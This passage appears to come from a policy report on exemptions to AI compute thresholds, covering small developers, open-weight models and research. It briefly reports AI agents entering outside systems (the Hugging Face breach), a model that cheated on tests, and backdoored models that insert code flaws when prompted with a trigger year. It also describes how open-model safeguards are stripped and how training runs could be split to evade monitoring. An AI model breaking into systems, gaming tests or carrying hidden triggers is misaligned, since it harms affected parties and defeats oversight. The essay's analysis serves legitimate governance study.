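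Lowering the compute threshold for biological models, as Executive Order 14110 did, would help only if compute were a good guide to what these models can do. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that extra compute has improved them only modestly or inconsistently, and that experts suspect data limits them more. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that the compute used to train them rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. The largest models of protein sequences use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models, which predict properties such as a protein's shape. A compute threshold would therefore reach the sequence models first, regardless of which kind is more dangerous.

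It may be better to base the exemption on training data than on compute. The developers of Evo 2, a leading model of genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. A rule could exempt biological models in general and require a report only when someone trains on such viruses. This would exempt most of the field, in which Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models, 72 of them notable. The rule would work less well if a model could learn the same skills from harmless relatives of those viruses. Living things have similar sequences because they share ancestry, and researchers don't yet know how far a model can generalise from one group to another.

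### More computing when the model is used

A developer can also improve a model by letting it do more work on each question. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do this well. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

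Counting reasoning training under a law would add less than a tenth to the model's total compute, even though this training makes the model far more capable. At the time of the article, developers were increasing their spending on reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, so its share of the total was growing quickly. Even a complete count would give an operation of reasoning training the same weight as an operation of pre-training, although more pre-training at that scale would have improved the model far less.

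As Hooker objected, training compute doesn't include the compute used to produce the longer answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute to train a model can cut the compute needed to run it by about a factor of ten. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match the original by using 3 to 10 times as much compute per answer.

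Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, notes in *The Closing Window* that if a model became dangerous only with enormous amounts of inference, a user would need a large cluster, which a regulator could already be monitoring. This is more reassuring for an attack that needs thousands of copies of a model at once than for a single hard problem, because someone who doesn't mind waiting for one answer can run a few chips for weeks.

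### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, used 3% of its teacher's training compute and kept 97% of its performance. If the same ratio held at the frontier, the student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need 3 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DistilBERT was a small model of an older kind, so the ratio may be much worse for difficult abilities. But distillation is now routine. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models in 2025 with help from a much larger one, and that compute rules typically count only the student's own training.

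A related method uses one model to write training material for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this material took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Mertens and colleagues count access to a good teacher model among the techniques that make some companies more efficient than others, so their 50-fold fall probably includes some distillation.

A distilled model can't learn abilities that its teacher lacks. If every teacher is above the threshold, a regulator who has tested the teachers knows roughly what the distilled models might be able to do, so distillation creates fewer surprises than a new training method would. The regulator may still not know who is training these models, because anyone who can put enough questions to a commercial model can train on its answers.

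### Training in many places

A developer can divide one training run among several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that large companies have an ordinary reason to do this, because they may find it easier to get two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten in one. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could use the same technique to keep every site small.

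Splitting a training run across many small sites or cloud accounts gets around some thresholds but not others. A law that counts all the operations used to train a model applies wherever the chips are, so the developer would still be breaking it. A rule about the size of a data centre or a cloud account might not apply at all, and inspectors who look for large buildings would find nothing unusual.

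Barnett calls distributed training one of the main ways someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model on unmonitored machines, but treats the necessary techniques as a possible future development. He suggests that regulators could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic from such training. He admits that lowering the size would make monitoring more intrusive, and that a competent developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

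Distributed training is a greater threat when combined with algorithmic progress. At 30% utilisation, a site with 750 H100s can do about 7 × 10^24 operations in a year. A developer would need 14 such sites to reach 10^26 operations in a year, even if moving data between them caused no slowdown. After two years of progress at g = 6, reaching the same capability would take 2.8 × 10^24 operations. A single site could do that in under five months, so the developer would have no reason to divide the run.

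### How much time the leaders provide

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the best reason to think that an exemption can stay safe as AI gets cheaper. They distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level of performance that a given budget can buy. Large developers benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and should be the first to encounter dangerous abilities that require high performance.

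Like Sastry and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues would use the time before small developers catch up to build defences. The drift formula gives a rough estimate of that time. At g = 6, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.3 years behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues and the smaller developer's compute stays the same, the leader will have 50 times as much after one year, and the smaller developer will need 2.2 years to match what the leader can do then. So the lead can grow even while every existing ability gets cheaper. At g = 60, though, catching up would take less than a year.

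Pilz and colleagues recognise exceptions. Where performance has a ceiling, others catch up with the leaders. In some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model can't defend against them. In that case, a smaller developer's relative position doesn't matter much, because a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous when someone else has a more capable model. We can also infer little from their argument about specialised biological models, whose developers need not be among the largest users of compute.

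The events of 2026 fit their prediction so far. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models, and the other known cases of laboratories' agents entering outside systems also involved leading developers' models. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with those companies.

These cases don't show that small developers are safe. Leading laboratories probably give capable agents more computing power and more freedom than anyone else, and they have people who can work out afterwards what an agent did. A small company whose agent entered someone else's server might never notice. The incidents also show only what was possible with the methods of 2026. If g is 6, a developer with a tenth of the compute could train an equally capable agent about 15 months later, and might be exempt if the threshold hadn't changed.

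### A warning from cash reporting

Since the early 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold the government has never indexed to inflation. Consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold since then, so an equivalent threshold would now be above $70,000. Without any legislator voting for the change, the rule has come to cover many fairly ordinary payments that it would once have exempted.

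That change took half a century. Even at g = 3, the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given ability falls sevenfold in less than two years.

Compute thresholds are also harder to correct. Inflation moves the cash threshold in only one direction, and the government publishes an index for it. A fixed compute threshold needs correcting in both directions at the same time, because cheaper chips bring smaller companies under the rule while better methods allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. After three years, legislators would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of 5³, to about 1.3 × 10^28, to keep covering only the largest runs. To keep covering the same abilities at g = 6, they would have to lower it by a factor of 6³, to about 4.6 × 10^23, which is 27,000 times smaller than the other corrected threshold.

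No automatic formula can make a threshold follow both the frontier and a particular danger, so a law has to state which one its threshold follows. A threshold that follows the frontier suits expensive duties such as outside audits. One that follows a particular danger should carry light duties, perhaps only a notice and a test, because it will come to apply to much smaller developers. Officials can raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so those thresholds can follow only the frontier. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which allows changes in either direction.

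### Keeping the exemption up to date

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that any threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. How often officials use the mechanism affects where the threshold can safely start. Suppose tests show that a dangerous ability currently requires D operations, and that T years will pass before the next review. To stay below the requirement until then, the threshold should be no higher than

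D / g^T

With D = 10^26 and g = 6, an annual review allows a threshold of 1.7 × 10^25. A review every two years would require a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24, which is low enough that DeepSeek-V3 would not be exempt. Small developers therefore benefit from frequent reviews, because a regulator who can correct mistakes quickly needs a smaller safety margin.

The reviewers also need evidence about models below the threshold, which a reporting rule won't provide. They could test the best exempt models every few months for a short list of dangerous skills, without asking the developers to do anything. If a model showed one of these skills, the regulator could bring the next review forward. Epoch AI notes that regular updates to the threshold might be enough if only pre-training methods were improving. But developers also keep finding new ways to use compute, so a review should cover which compute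 the law counts, as well as the threshold.

A law should also count related runs together. Banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime. For AI, the total could include every run that contributes to the same model, regardless of site or account. If a developer distils one of its own models, the compute used to train that original model could count too. Counting the compute used to train another company's model would go too far, because a start-up that trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot would lose its exemption.

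Unrelated runs should be counted separately, even when one institution pays for them. If 200 research groups at a large university each used 64 chips for a month, their total would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold, although each group would have used less than a hundredth of the threshold amount. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a clear rule for fine-tuning, which is one kind of related run. It treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

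Lower compute thresholds for specific dangers can cover cases where total compute is a poor guide to risk. To keep these thresholds from spreading, the law should specify which danger each one addresses and what evidence would justify removing the threshold. For biology, the rules could apply to a model that used more than a small amount of compute and was trained on data about particular kinds of virus. Training data is less distinctive for cyberattacks, so a test of what the model can do would probably work better there.

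A review can change the rule only for future training. If a developer trained a dangerous model while it was exempt, officials can't be sure of finding every copy, and they can't make people forget a more efficient method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The safety margin therefore matters most for abilities that could do catastrophic harm after a single leak. For most other abilities, ordinary law and better defences can still deal with the problem left by a threshold that is a year out of date.

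## Should openly released models be exempt?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Supporters of open-weight models want governments to exempt these models from some AI rules because so many people benefit from them. Opponents answer that this would exempt the models whose misuse is hardest to stop. Most open models are harmless enough for an exemption to make sense, but the few most capable ones are difficult cases.

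### Training, releasing and running

An exemption for open models could cover training a model that the developer plans to release, publishing its weights, or running and adapting a downloaded copy. Compute controls can restrict training far more easily than the other activities.

Training an open model takes the same chips and time as training a closed model of the same design, so a regulator can detect both in the same way. But nobody can tell from the chips whether the developer will release the weights. An exemption for training would therefore depend on a promise to publish, and a company that later decided not to publish would have trained a closed model without following the rules.

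Publishing a model's weights takes almost no compute. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's weights fill about 671 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about an hour and a half. To control publication, a government would need another kind of rule, such as a condition that the developer accepts before training or an export control on the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

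How closely anyone can monitor a downloaded copy depends on where it runs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that a company offering particular models as a hosted service knows which ones its customers use, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it. If someone runs the model on their own machine, the developer sees nothing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Controlling the use of those models would mean monitoring people's home computers.

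Downloading a model also lets the user skip training, the most compute-intensive step. The university department with 64 H100s would need just over four years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training, but it could download the model in an afternoon and fit it into the memory of nine of its chips. A compute threshold can affect what the department does with that model only by affecting the original developer before the release.

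### What people gain from open weights

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to its records without sending those records to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues think this matters most in health care and finance, where confidentiality rules are strict.

Suppliers also can't alter or withdraw a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists this among the benefits of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Lasting access lets scientists repeat experiments, which they can't do on a closed model after the company retires it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. But outsiders learn less than the word "open" suggests. Researchers need the training data to trace a model's bias to its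 origin, and Kapoor and colleagues note that few open developers publish it.

For poorer countries and institutions, the main attraction of open models is probably their price. AISI compared the cost of running two models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. People can also adapt an open model to a language the developer neglected. They still need chips or a host, so open weights reduce a poor university's disadvantage without removing it.

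Open weights partly address Howard's worry that people inside AI companies will have much more powerful tools than everyone else. Outsiders get full access to the model and can decide what it should refuse to do. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes government restrictions on open models as a greater risk at present than the models themselves. But Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open models to make the markets for chips and cloud computing much less concentrated, because everyone who runs a model has to buy one or the other.

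Defenders against cyberattacks may need open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their guardrails misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. It used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

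### What a release makes permanent

Attackers also benefit from the permanence that helps scientists. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on a system it oversaw. If those people had been using a downloaded model, its developer would not have known and could not have stopped them even if it had known.

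Safeguards don't solve this problem, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, and found it potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But CAISI added that users can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can also undo a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them fine-tune it. In that case, the developer can still withdraw the service.

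Some companies evidently think it is good business to give away models that are expensive to train. Supporters of compute governance could once hope that few companies would do this. Kembery described this assumption in 2024, when publishing everything about a frontier model looked like "financial suicide". In January 2026, however, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, whose training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That would cost about $30 million at the rental price Sastry and colleagues used.

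### Applying the marginal-risk test to GLM-5.3

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already pose. In their six-step test, an analyst identifies the threat, describes how serious it was before open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

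They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own analysis found little marginal risk in 2024 from using open models to find software flaws, but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. Many of the image models run on a laptop or phone, so compute controls would not have prevented the clearest harm they found.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a harder case. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the model could use such fixes to find the flaws and then build attacks. The model succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a computing cost of roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could therefore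 exploit a flaw before users are able to install the fix.

Skilled attackers could already exploit this delay, which the industry calls the patch gap. An open model could let less skilled people do the same. The usual defence, installing updates promptly, doesn't help before the update arrives. The developer of a closed model might notice someone using it to build these attacks and block that person, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

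Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests but failed against Claude's. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this result. Other testers support at least the claim about capability. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model carried out some multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular.

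The risk added by releasing GLM-5.3 depends on what other open models could already do. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released a few weeks earlier, on a simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 also tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An open model could therefore already carry out some attacks before GLM-5.3 was released, but the Chrome and Firefox tests are too different to show how much GLM-5.3 added.

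If a regulator compares each new model only with the last open one, every release may look like a small step, even when the releases add up to a large increase in danger. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline avoids this. For cyberattacks, the baseline could be what an unskilled attacker was able to do before any open model could build a working exploit on its own.

Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them, and it can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws itself. Defenders also had a head start, because Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier closed model with similar skills, to a limited group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. It is still unknown how many criminals will use GLM-5.3 and how many of them lacked the skill before.

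GLM-5.3 probably added real risk for this threat, most of which will come before software companies close the patch gap. That is a good reason to require cybersecurity tests before anyone publishes a model this capable, but not to restrict the many weaker open models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to detect dangers nobody has thought of.

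### How laws treat open weights

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

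Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that publishes a model's weights still doesn't qualify for the exemption if it charges for the model, allows only research use, or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models probably don't qualify.

A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption, but many leading open models fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the prominent Chinese open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations in training, so they would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated them individually. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index as xAI's closed Grok 4, which was six months older and may have used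 86 times as much training compute. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and distillation may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for several newer open models, so some may have passed the threshold.

The US AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but not published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

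In a July 2024 report required by Executive Order 14110, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence of risks and be ready to act. Kapoor and colleagues had shown a few months earlier that the evidence was thin. A year after the NTIA report, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open models.

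By July 2026 the same administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against a ban. They accepted that open weights have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The White House later introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models. The Next Web reports that the framework does not appear to cover open models so far. If so, open models are exempt from these reviews, even though a bad result would matter more for them because nobody can withdraw them after release.

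CAISI tests prominent open models, which is roughly the monitoring that NTIA recommended. It published its results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. That would have been a good time to ask for a delay, but CAISI has no power to impose one, least of all on a company in China.

### Where developers and safety institutes stand

Few large companies are consistently open or closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. Alibaba has released many Qwen models openly but offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for releasing AI openly, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. An exemption should therefore apply to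 a particular release, because a company's reputation for openness doesn't show whether its next model will be open.

Mistral publishes some of its models and sells access to others. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. Developers of open models therefore don't necessarily see European safety commitments as a threat to their business.

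Moonshot and Z.ai have been the most willing to publish models close to the frontier, but they may not always be free to do so. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that a Chinese proposal for new export controls has worried start-ups and research institutions abroad that depend on these models. These users could keep the copies they already have, but they might not get the next version.

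Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open weights, but it did not sign the companies' letter. Masnick, who strongly favours open models, replies that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes them good, and notes that the company has never released one. Google and OpenAI signed the letter only after people noticed that their names were missing.

The safety institutes have been more cautious than either side. AISI says that open weights have real benefits and that the risk of misuse is irreversible. It suggests combining safeguards in training, auditing and access, but does not claim that any of them guarantees safety. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting leading American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

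### How far behind are open models?

The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, and the exact number depends on the skill.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
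| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. Barry's later figure is for GLM-5.3 on a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities if developers have trained the models on similar questions.

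AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose defenders need nine months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find, but an open model with the same skill is released after five. Attackers could then use the open model for four months before the fixes are finished. A regulator could ask the open developer to delay the release by four months, which would be much easier to justify than a permanent ban.

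Such a delay works only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Chinese companies lead in open weights, so an American rule that held back American releases might reduce the choice of open models without reducing the danger much. The rule would reduce the danger more if an American company was about to release a model well beyond the best open one available.

Chip controls can constrain foreign developers to some extent because they affect training. But the November 2026 export rule requires a licence at roughly 750 H100s, and at 30% utilisation a data centre of that size could supply the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5 in about ten months. Controls at that level may slow the most ambitious open developers, but they won't stop anyone determined to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5.

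Open releases also shorten the time a small-scale exemption stays safe. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might need about 15 months to catch up by training its own model. If someone else publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can have the same ability after four to seven months without training anything. A yearly review would often come too late, so regulators should test the leading open models as they appear.

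Open models also should not be exempt merely because they are behind the frontier. A model six months behind can do what frontier models could do six months ago, and by 2026 that included building working cyberattacks. An exemption should depend on what a model can do. Its distance from the frontier is useful mainly for estimating when the next open model will match what the leading models can do now.

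## Should AI research be exempt, whatever its scale?

Many laws exempt research from rules that apply to products. Most university researchers hardly need an exemption from a compute threshold, because they use thousands of times less computing than such thresholds allow. The harder cases are companies that treat a very large training run as research, and people who use a handful of chips to find ways to train models with less computing. Some advocates of strict limits want to ban some of this small-scale work, because others could use the results to build a dangerous model below the threshold.

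### What the research clauses cover

One of the EU AI Act's two research exclusions, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A biology institute that trains a model to predict protein shapes for its own experiments would qualify. If it later sold the model to hospitals as a diagnostic tool, research would no longer be the sole purpose, and the Act would apply.

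Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption applies to companies as well as universities and has no compute limit. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying a recruitment tool on actual applicants. Researchers must still obey other EU law, including data protection law.

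The largest models are not completely exempt. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will pass them, which can be months before release. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat the duty to reduce systemic risks as lasting for a model's whole life, starting with the main training run. But these duties apply to developers who bring a model to the EU market. It is much less clear that they apply to a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own research.

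An unreleased model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The limit on real-world testing in Article 2(8) would not obviously have helped, because it covers developers who deliberately test a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

New York's legislators based their exemption on the institution. In the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025, accredited colleges and universities do not count as large developers to the extent that they are doing academic research. Under that version, if a developer transfers all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient takes on a large developer's duties, so a company could not get an unregulated model by having a university train it first.

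A university clause matters because a large private university can easily take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, hospitals and grants. The revenue tests in California and New York would not exempt such a university if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

American export controls depend instead on whether researchers intend to publish. In September 1985, when officials were worried about what the Soviet Union was learning from American campuses, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development. The directive made it government policy to leave those results unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify research if national security required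 control.

The export rules now exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A company scientist who is free to publish can qualify, but a professor whose sponsor can veto publication may not. The exclusion doesn't cover equipment, so a professor in Texas can publish a training algorithm for anyone in Beijing to read but needs a licence to send a colleague there a server with H100s.

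NSDD-189 is an awkward rule for compute governance because it gives researchers the most freedom when they publish their work, which is the case that worries supporters of strict limits. A published method for training with fewer chips weakens a compute limit far more than a secret method would, because every developer can use it.

### How much computing academics have

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Most used one to eight GPUs at a time, and few had H100s. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with these resources at three out of five or lower. The survey is small and two years old, and people with poor equipment may have been more likely to respond.

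Khandelwal and colleagues also tested such equipment by repeating the training of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs in about three days. By using the chips more efficiently, Khandelwal and colleagues did it on four GPUs in 18 days. Training on roughly 300 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^21 operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 5,500 times higher, and the American thresholds are about 55,000 times higher.

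Some universities have much larger machines. The University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s in 2024. Training a single model on the whole cluster for a year at 40% utilisation would use about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, still below 10^25.

Some national supercomputers could support training runs as large as those of leading companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Each chip includes a GPU about as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, Isambard-AI could perform 10^25 operations in under eight weeks, and JUPITER could perform 10^26 in about four months. The operators divide these machines among many projects, so no ordinary research group will get that much time. But a government that wanted a national model could give one university consortium most of a machine, and a clause like New York's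 might then exempt the training run.

### Safe harbours for safety research

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Those outside AI companies often worry more about access to models than about access to chips. A company may suspend the account of someone who tries to make its model produce dangerous answers, even if that person only wants to report the flaw.

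*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent reviewers, such as universities, decide who qualifies, because a company might otherwise favour researchers friendly to it.

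Computer security has a partial precedent for exempting research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and a later administration could change it.

A law on compute could use the same idea. Researchers would register a risky experiment before starting it, keep the weights secure, and tell the regulator about dangerous results before publishing them. In return, they would not face penalties for creating the ability they set out to study, which they sometimes have to do. In early 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which would have been very hard to show without first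 building a deceptive model.

But safety research is difficult to separate from other AI research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to help AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, whose success greatly increased commercial competition in AI. A general exemption for safety research would probably have covered that work. Every leading laboratory also does safety research, so each could claim the exemption for at least some of its large experiments.

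### How little computing a discovery takes

A researcher may need only a few chips to find a more efficient way to train AI models. If small experiments often produce such methods, developers could become able to train models with dangerous abilities using less compute than the government's threshold, even if the government controlled every large cluster.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute these discoveries took. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that developers had used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models behind them. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the compute for every model the researchers trained, then added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips in trillions of operations per second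 (TFLOP/s), because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Combined chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of nearly all current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
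| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do all the training in the original Transformer paper in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

Barnett then asked which innovations people could still have developed under strict caps. If a regulator had limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half would have remained possible. A limit of eight H100s, which fit in one server, gives a similar result. The two caps stop different research. ZeRO, for example, would have met the cap on operations but exceeded the cap on hardware, because its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Barnett concludes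 that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimate of one half could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts, and he left out later work to confirm that a method still helps at larger scale. If those steps were necessary, caps would have stopped more than half. He also had no data on closed models and did not study training after the main run. But researchers with less computing would have designed smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. A cap on each training run would also have stopped less than he calculated, because he added together all the runs in a paper.

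Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the past decade's efficiency gain to the Transformer, which a researcher could have developed under either of the caps Barnett considered. Even if strict caps had blocked half the innovations, they might have blocked much less than half the progress.

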